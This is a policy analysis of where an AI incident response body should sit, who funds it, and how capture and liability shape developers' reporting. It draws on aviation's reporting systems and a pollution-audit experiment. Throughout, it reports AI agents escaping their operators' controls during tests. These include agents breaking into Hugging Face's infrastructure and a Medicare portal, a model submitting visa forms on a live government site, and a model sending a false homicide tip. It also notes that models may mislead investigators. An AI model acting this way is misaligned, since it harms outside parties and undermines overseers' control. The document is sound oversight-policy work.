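# Where to host an AI incident response body, who should pay for it, and how it can lose its independence

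## What an AI incident response body does and what can compromise it

An AI incident response body receives reports when an advanced AI system causes harm or escapes the limits its operator set, coordinates the response, and publishes the lessons. Computer security has had such bodies since 1988, when Carnegie Mellon University founded the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC), and aviation, electricity and finance have their own versions. For AI, the work is still split among government agencies, the companies that train the models and a few outside investigators. If one body is to bring this work together, where it is hosted and who pays for it will affect whether companies confide in it and whether the public can believe what it publishes.

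A case from October 2026 shows the difficulty on a small scale. During a test, Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. According to the State Department's count, reported in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

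It was unclear who should have received the report. Anthropic told the State Department, briefed the White House and published its own account. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) notes that this account did not name the government website. The State Department could manage its own forms, but it had no particular means of finding out why the model had done this or whether other companies' models were doing the same. The White House had no procedure for such reports. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and a few days later put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process.

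A much larger event in July had already put the question before lawmakers. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) bypassed the company's controls, reached the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July. METR, a research non-profit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. An incident body in contact with both companies might have made the connection sooner, but only if someone at OpenAI had noticed something to report.

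### The five tasks

Intake, the receiving of reports, depends on an address that people know and are willing to use. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Intake also depends on confidentiality. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A non-profit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI calls the suit meritless. A host that cannot protect the reports it receives, or that also brings prosecutions, should expect less detailed ones.

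Triage is the sorting of reports by seriousness and kind, and it takes speed and technical skill. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. A spam filter caught it and no investigator saw it, so it ranks near the bottom by harm done, but it is harder to classify by kind. Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or use accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything that could do damage. However, the company conceded in a statement reprinted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Someone has to decide whether the model broke a limit that any sensible person would have understood or the operator forgot to set one, because the remedy differs.

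That case also shows the limits of fast triage. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026), which also reports that the police publicly called the delay unacceptable. A well-run body could have shortened the nine days, but the 72 depended on Anthropic's own monitoring. Participants in a workshop run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, also warned that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

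Coordination means getting the developer, the affected party and any contractors to work from the same facts, and warning others who have the same weakness. Much of this now happens through blog posts. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and it encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. Google, by contrast, took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta write that it did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A coordinating body needs staff whom rival companies and foreign governments will answer, and rules that let those staff pass on a warning without revealing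 who supplied it.

Outside parties need this service most. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the agent reached an outside party. The writer is an executive at the security firm Mitiga, so he has a commercial interest in companies being worried, and his further estimate of more than 80 incidents is his own tally. Still, the named cases include a model repository, a national health portal and a visa form.

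Analysis, the work of finding out why an incident happened, makes the heaviest technical demands. An AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so an investigator may be unable to replay the incident. According to coverage of the NIST workshop by ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, model providers, resellers and cloud companies may also hold records the investigator needs, and existing contracts may not oblige them to hand these over. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful behaviour, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They write that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this, so an analyst cannot simply ask the model what it did. The host has to be able to hire people who can read logs and model internals, and to get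 them access to both.

Finally, the body needs a host that will let it publish findings that embarrass people, including its funder and other parts of the same government. In the visa case, Anthropic left out which website the model had used, and the public learned it from a State Department official. Hoefer argues for publishing because one strange event is easy to dismiss, but a collection of reports can show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Publishing is in tension with collecting reports, though, because the body must promise secrecy to the people who report and openness to everyone else. A host that is good at one may be poor at the other. An intelligence agency keeps secrets well but publishes little, while a university publishes readily but may have trouble resisting a court's demand for its files.

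### Host, payer, mandate and capture

The host is the institution that employs the body's staff and is legally answerable for it. The payer funds the body and may be someone else, as when a government funds a university centre. The mandate is the body's tasks and powers, together with the statute, order, contract or charter that grants them. The choice of instrument matters mostly because it determines who can end the mandate. Only a legislature can repeal a statute, but an agency can let a contract lapse and a president acting alone can withdraw an executive order.

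An AI incident response body is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in a report can stop it from accepting the report, change its conclusions or delay publication. A body might have full freedom in its analysis but almost none over what it publishes, so it makes sense to assess its independence separately for each task.

Loss of independence is usually called capture, an idea that comes from the study of regulators. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments can grant subsidies, keep out new competitors and prop up prices, and he reasoned that a few firms each gain a great deal from these favours while each voter loses too little to fight them. The firms therefore organise and offer votes and money, and the public mostly does not.

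Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that people alleged regulatory capture too easily. They defined it as regulation consistently or repeatedly turning away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Proving it requires a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry intended this shift and worked for it. Capture is weak if the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if it is worse off. By this standard, a finding that pleases a developer does not prove capture on its own, because the developer may have been right.

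An incident body usually cannot fix prices or exclude competitors, so the favours it can grant are smaller, such as giving an incident a low severity grade, delaying a notice or leaving out a company's name. Carpenter and Moss's wording also covers only capture by industry, but an incident body may depend just as heavily on a security agency for money, cleared staff or legal cover. Capture of such a body is better understood as its decisions consistently favouring a party it depends on over the public interest, whether that party is a developer or a government agency.

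Capture by a developer does different damage from capture by a security agency. A developer wants its incidents to look minor and stay out of the news. A security agency may not care about the developer's reputation, but it may want to classify a report, pass it to investigators without telling the company that sent it, or keep quiet about a software flaw it would like to use. In either case, outsiders may see only that the body has published nothing. Finding out which kind of capture was responsible would require an internal record of who asked for a delay and why, which is a reason for the body to keep one from the start.

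In the United States, the people shaping the reporting channel so far have national security as their main job. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the head of the SI Force, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, who is designing the reporting process, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. This does not amount to capture, which takes a series of decisions that nobody has had time to make.

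### Who receives reports now

No general federal law obliges an American developer to report that its model has behaved dangerously. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list rules written for other purposes that might apply. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and state laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to report it if nobody outside the company is harmed. The SI Force called disclosure an obligation in October but named no penalty for failing to disclose.

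A week later, on 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The central term is "SI control incident", because US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term applies when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator used to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, which would help with the Philadelphia tip. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the developer.

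"Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an adversary directed. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. An event can be both a control incident, because an AI system is its source, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident, because its target is a computer system or the information on it. The attack on Hugging Face appears to have been both. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

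Under the reporting practices, a developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet whatever legal duties apply, and then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the centre within NIST that tests advanced models, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The developer should also tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* paraphrases it. All ten practices are for the organisations that run the agents, and none commits CAISSI or the NSA to triage a report, warn other companies or publish anything. The practices give the United States a place to send reports and a vocabulary, but they leave the other four tasks unassigned.

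The practices carry out part of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented at the NIST workshop in *AI Incident Management*. The plan calls for the government to build AI incident response into existing doctrine and practice. It also recommends a new information sharing and analysis centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure.

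Elsewhere the duties are legal ones, with narrower triggers.

| Law | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident": death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, where there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |
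| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | DIGIT, the state office that monitors incidents and enforces the Act | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Serious incident" with one of the most powerful general-purpose models: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |

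Illinois has passed a law similar to New York's, with the same 72-hour deadline and also in force from 2027. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition. The visa applications clearly do not meet it, because nobody was harmed and the model was not deceiving Anthropic. An official incident body that relied on these triggers would have missed most of what developers disclosed in 2026.

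In the only case so far of a regulator acting on a report, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because it caused no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably none of the other listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. A developer's lawyer might well conclude that disclosing less would be safer next time.

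### Where a body could sit

A government safety institute, such as CAISSI or the British government's AI Security Institute, already tests advanced models and could add incident work. A university centre could run the body under a long-term government contract, which is how CERT/CC is run. An intelligence agency could host it, and would already have skilled staff and secure handling. Developers could pay for an industry association, like the information sharing and analysis centres that banks and electricity companies use to exchange warnings. They could also join a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision, as American securities brokers do. Congress could create a separate investigations board, and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 for one with five members and no regulatory powers. Several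 governments could also set up a body jointly, since an agent being tested in California can break into a portal in Australia.

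## Why developers report incidents, and why reporting is kept apart from punishment

Whichever host is chosen, the incident response body will depend on developers to tell it things that outsiders cannot see. Existing laws compel few such reports, so a firm that has had an incident can usually choose whether to report it, and it will weigh the risks of reporting against the risks of staying silent. American aviation has dealt with the same problem for fifty years, mostly by keeping the people who collect reports separate from the people who punish.

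### The firm's choice

Suppose a firm knows about an incident, nobody outside does, and the firm wants to minimise its expected losses. It reports when

h·E + c − v < q·P

The left side is the net cost of reporting: h is the chance that the report reaches an enforcer or a rival, E is the loss if it does, c is the cost of preparing the report, and v is the value of the help the firm gets in return, such as a warning about a flaw another developer has found. On the right side, q is the chance that the incident comes out even if the firm doesn't report it, and P is the loss in that case, including any fine for not reporting and the embarrassment of having hidden the incident.

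The figures in this table are illustrative, not estimates, and are in millions of dollars. E is 20, c is 0.5 and v is 1 throughout.

| Situation | h | q | P | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Does the firm report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-protected channel | 0.05 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Leaky channel | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 9.5 | 4 | No |
| Leaky channel, higher penalty for silence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 9.5 | 10 | Yes, narrowly |
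| Leaky channel, higher penalty, incident hard to discover | 0.5 | 0.02 | 100 | 9.5 | 2 | No |
| Well-protected channel, incident hard to discover | 0.05 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in how confidential the channel is. When h, the chance that a report reaches an enforcer, is 0.05, reporting costs the firm 0.05 × 20 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, well below the 4 that staying silent costs. When h is 0.5, reporting costs 9.5, so the firm stays silent. The break-even point is h = 0.225, so a body that lets one report in four reach an enforcer would get no reports from this firm.

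A legislature can try to get the firm to report again by punishing silence. If h stays at 0.5, P has to rise from 40 to more than 95 before the firm will report. That may be achievable, but it depends on q, the chance that the incident comes out anyway. If q is only 2 per cent, P has to exceed 475. Most near misses are about this unlikely to come out, because they have no victim to complain, so fines work worst on the events that an incident body has no other way to learn about.

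A fine for the incident itself, rather than for hiding it, adds to both E and P. In the leaky case, adding 60 to each raises the cost of reporting to 39.5 and the cost of silence to only 10, so the firm has even more reason to keep quiet. Such a fine discourages reporting whenever h is larger than q.

Current legal penalties vary widely. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which at q = 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the cost of silence. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the European Union, a developer of general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and for a large developer that could outweigh all the other terms in the calculation. But the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates the companies that send them, so h is 1 from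 the start. The fine can also apply to the safety failure that the report describes, which raises E.

OpenAI's duty to tell the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face was unclear, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* also raises doubts about how much the Act requires. The model suggests that OpenAI reported anyway because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so q was close to 1. Other developers disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late and, in some cases, only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The model explains Anthropic's disclosures less well, since Anthropic searched its own records for old incidents and then published them. It may have expected somebody to find them after OpenAI's announcement, or it may value a reputation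 for candour, and the public record doesn't show which.

The model assumes the firm already knows about the incident, but a heavy penalty for concealing known incidents gives a firm a reason not to look very hard. It also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, when an engineer who wants to report may work for a lawyer who does not. And it treats E as one quantity, though its parts call for different remedies. Gold Eagle is a federal programme through which companies share newly found software flaws and details of model behaviour. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that firms will hold back if sharing exposes them to liability, antitrust trouble or damage to their reputation. A government can reduce the legal risks, but it can do little about reputation except leave out names.

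### NASA's reporting system for pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning those at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and penalises pilots, set up such a channel in 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who used it. Pilots and air traffic controllers were wary because the agency receiving their reports could also take away their licences. In the model's terms, the FAA had offered to lower E but had left h at 1, so the channel's success depended on whether pilots believed the offer. The FAA concluded that a third party would do better. In August 1975 it agreed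 to pay for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which would be hosted by NASA, an agency with aviation expertise and no authority over pilots. ASRS opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant fills in a form with a strip for their name and contact details. At least two analysts, typically experienced pilots or controllers, read the report within a few days. They look first for urgent hazards and may telephone the reporter to clarify the account. If they find an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer without revealing the source. NASA then date-stamps the identity strip, posts it back to the reporter without keeping a copy, and removes other details that could identify the people or the airline. After that, the report goes into a public database and sometimes into the newsletter *Callback*.

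Two separate legal protections support this procedure, and people often confuse them. The first is an FAA regulation that bars the agency from using a NASA report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. The second is a waiver of sanctions, which applies when the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from radar data. The FAA still makes a formal finding that the pilot broke the rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly, and the FAA had proved no other violation against the pilot in the previous five years. The stamped strip is the pilot's evidence of having reported on time.

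Accidents and crimes fall outside both protections. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the reporter's name still on them. These exceptions prevent people from using a report to escape the consequences of a crash or a deliberate act. They probably do the system little harm, since investigators will look into a crash anyway.

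The waiver makes a report work like insurance against a penalty. The more likely it is that the FAA noticed the mistake, the more a pilot gains by filing, so better detection brings in more reports even if penalties stay the same. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 8,000 a month by the early 2020s, though some of that growth came from electronic filing and from airlines' internal programmes, which forward their reports to NASA.

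The insurance also skews which incidents pilots report to NASA. They have most reason to report mistakes that somebody else could have recorded, such as leaving an assigned altitude, and less reason to report a lapse that only they know about. NASA cautions that its data cannot measure how often anything happens, and that the number of reports on a type of event is only a minimum. The accounts are one-sided and mostly unverified, and analysts cannot ask follow-up questions once NASA has returned the strip. ASRS is good at showing that a hazard exists, for example that crews keep misreading a certain chart. An AI body that copied it could learn that agents keep escaping a certain kind of test environment, but not the rate of escapes per thousand tests or whether that rate was rising.

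### The accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) deals with events that nobody can hide. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and a crash is public within minutes anyway. With q near 1, the remaining difficulties are getting complete evidence from companies that expect lawsuits and publishing conclusions that some of them will dislike.

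Congress first placed the board inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 in flight over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the aircraft. The FAA let the manufacturer address the problem through voluntary service bulletins instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost the same door near Paris, and 346 people died. Later that year Congress passed an Act moving the board out of the department, reasoning that an investigator has to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies because its findings may criticise them.

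The board cannot enforce its recommendations. The Transportation Secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and explain any refusal, and the board publishes the exchange. By the board's own count, recipients have acted on more than four in five of its recommendations. That share is high for an agency whose only leverage is publicity, but it includes easy recommendations as well as hard ones, and the board itself decides whether a response is good enough.

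A federal statute forbids litigants to use any part of the board's report in a civil suit for damages, but the board interprets this as covering only its analysis and its finding of probable cause. Litigants can use its investigators' factual reports, and the investigators can testify about what they saw but not give opinions. Families of the dead can therefore still sue using those facts, but they have to persuade a jury, without the board's conclusions, that the facts amount to fault. The statute does not stop the FAA from opening its own case.

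Such a rule has two benefits, and neither requires forgiving the company. Its engineers can discuss possible causes with investigators without later seeing the board's conclusion presented to a jury as a verdict, and the board can name the most probable cause without worrying that its choice will decide a billion-dollar claim.

The board uses what it calls the party system to get technical knowledge that its small staff lacks. It invites the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the unions to supply experts who work under its direction, and the FAA takes part by right. Lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants may not take part. The parties help to gather facts and can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis. A RAND Corporation study that the board commissioned in the late 1990s found that the parties' interests could compromise this arrangement,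 particularly after major accidents with large sums at stake, and recommended that the board draw more on independent experts. Victims' families have similarly complained that the manufacturer helps to collect the evidence while they do not.

After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board told the Senate that Boeing had been slow to supply the names of workers who might have handled the panel. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had discussed the unfinished investigation with reporters. The board could discipline Boeing, but it still needed the company to explain how it builds aircraft. An AI investigator would depend even more on the developer, which holds the model and the logs and employs most of the people who know how to read them.

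The board's independence also depends on its members' job security. Its five members serve five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one political party, and the statute lets a president remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving any of these reasons, and Brown sued. The same month, the Supreme Court let Trump's removals from two other independent agencies, the labour relations and civil service boards, stand while those cases continued. The board's chair still criticised the FAA severely that summer, at hearings on the January 2025 collision over the Potomac, which killed 67 people. But members who criticise a president's agencies now have less reason to expect the statute to protect their jobs.

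### Adapting aviation's rules to AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and proposes combining three kinds of reporting because no single kind is enough. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists could report what they saw. One federal framework would set minimum requirements that agencies could adapt, and reports would go to an independent outside organisation. An independent agency would investigate the significant incidents and recommend remedies.

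The argument for combining them is that each leaves gaps. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Citizen reporting for AI already exists, and Dixon and Frase found two databases that were actively collecting incidents. The AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents by September 2023, and AIAAIC had more than 1,100 entries by that July. Both relied on people sending in media reports, and they defined harm differently, so researchers could not easily combine their data. A database built from news stories will also miss anything that a developer kept inside its own laboratory.

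Public reports raise q in the model, an effect that Dixon and Frase do not stress. A company that knows outsiders can report to the same body has more reason to report first. The body can also compare public reports with developers' reports. If outsiders keep reporting events that developers left out, the body has evidence of underreporting, which ASRS mostly lacks.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a more recent proposal from the AI governance think tank GovAI, starts with the attack on Hugging Face. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share lessons with one another routinely. The investigations into the attack were voluntary and limited, and GovAI judged that they left important questions open.

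GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, better ways of tracing an agent to the company that ran it, and checks that developers carry out their plans to fix failures. Alongside these measures, it proposes piloting safe harbours, which would shield a firm from specified penalties if it reports early and candidly. The combination makes sense in terms of the model, because tracing agents raises q, duties to report raise P, and a safe harbour lowers E. Firms would have no strong reason to report if they were offered only a safe harbour, while duties without one would tend to produce reports from which lawyers had removed anything useful.

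Aviation's separation of reporting from punishment will not transfer directly to AI, partly because the FAA could waive its own sanctions. No single American agency can make a comparable promise to an AI developer, which may face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department, state attorneys general, foreign regulators and private plaintiffs. Only Congress could bind most of them. It did something similar in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which bars regulators from bringing enforcement actions based solely on a company's mandatory report and keeps the report itself out of court.

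Removing names from reports will also help less in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly through Dulles, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and readers would know at once who wrote an anonymous account of 1,200 agents attacking a model repository. Anonymity would protect only the less distinctive reports, so an AI body would need legal limits on what others may do with the reports it receives. Anonymity might work better for individual employees than for their employers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel advising California's governor wants whistleblower protection to also cover contractors and former employees, whom a developer could otherwise punish for speaking.

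The same panel would cut California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Faster reports would help anyone with the same weakness, but after two days a developer may know little about the cause. A short first notice followed by a fuller, better-protected report would suit the evidence available at each stage. The first notice need only give the time, the systems affected and whether the agent is still running, so developers would be less tempted to have lawyers rewrite it.

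The dispute over no-fault investigation extends beyond the United States. Australia has set up a Cyber Incident Review Board to examine significant cyber incidents without assigning fault. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, predicted that the board's approach to liability would limit its effect. Protecting a report need not mean protecting the company. Under the NTSB's rules a court can still find an airline liable, and under ASRS the FAA still records the violation. The protections cover what people told investigators, and the ASRS protections excuse only inadvertent lapses by people with clean records.

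### What the November 2026 advice covers

The White House task force began by warning AI laboratories that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A day later its head, Jay Clayton, said in an interview that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting and that a developer was responsible if its product hacked a website. He also asked companies for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the government, which is hard to reconcile with the warning and his other remarks.

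On 12 November the task force appeared to change course and advised federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Press accounts differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg, citing an anonymous official, described the advice as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents and a departure from the earlier threats. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's story and credits Semafor with reporting the meeting first, says the limits would last 12 months and agencies could extend them.

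Other accounts describe relief for the targets of attacks. According to Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, a report for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the task force urged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. He quotes its reasoning about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that also refers to companies affected by AI-driven attacks. It adds that agencies should give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and should protect operators of critical infrastructure from punitive action. CNA describes two separate agenda items: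 Emil Michael's work on standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways for infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

On balance, the evidence favours the narrower reading. The task force's quoted reasoning is about defenders whose precautions have gone out of date, which is a poor reason to excuse a company whose own agent broke into somebody else's network. The provision on good-faith reports is loosely worded, so a developer's lawyer could argue that an escaped agent is a cybersecurity incident that the developer voluntarily reported. A developer would have a better claim if outsiders using AI had attacked it. But in a repeat of the July attack, the advice would clearly help a company in Hugging Face's position and would probably not help one in OpenAI's. Bloomberg is right that the tone had softened, but the October warnings to developers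 still stand.

For developers, then, h remains high. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the task force and attended the meeting, and his agency has been investigating AI companies. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a Justice Department group, announced on 5 November, that organises civil and criminal enforcement on AI and is the department's main contact with the White House task force. The department's memorandum mainly targets foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, so a developer that reports an escaped agent may never hear from a prosecutor, but a cautious lawyer would still notice that the report could reach one in a few steps.

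Even if regulators extended the advice to developers, it would cover only part of E. Suppose that federal regulators account for 5 of the 20 million in the illustrative case, and private and state lawsuits for the other 15. With full federal relief and h at 0.5, reporting would cost 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 − 1 = 7, and silence would still cost 4. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks the same autumn, and advice to federal agencies could not have stopped him. The 12-month relief would also have to keep protecting developers for the incidents they reported after the 12 months end, because an enforcement case can easily take more than a year to begin.

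Any extension would meet opposition. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC opposes a Senate bill that would limit technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them, arguing that AI is already a growing threat to data security. This is a strong objection to excusing firms from liability for an incident, because a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to spend money on prevention. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that keeps the report out of court but does not affect the logs, the witnesses or the victims' claims. A separate 2015 law protects companies that warn one another, and it lapses on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts, according to Lee, Sattineni and Healey (2026), in *SIPA Cyber Regulations Watch*.

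## How the source of money changes what a body finds

Legal protection may persuade a developer to report an incident, but the incident response body still has to decide how serious it was, what caused it and how much to publish. Its funders may influence those decisions. Nobody has measured this effect for AI incidents, but researchers have measured similar effects in pollution auditing, bond rating, bank supervision and drug approval, where examiners also judge firms that have a stake in the answer.

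### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required heavily polluting plants to send the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a yearly audit with air and water readings from three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme's safeguards looked reasonable. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would cost a typical textile plant about 40,000 rupees if done properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

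The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones for 2009 and 2010. For the second group they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
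- In the second year they tied the auditor's pay to accuracy, so that the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Late in the second year the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Suspiciously, about 73 per cent of the auditors' readings lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80 per cent.

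The new rules seem to have changed how auditors reported, not just attracted more honest ones. In the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Average pollution at those plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, which the board was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. The share of plants within the pollution limits hardly changed.

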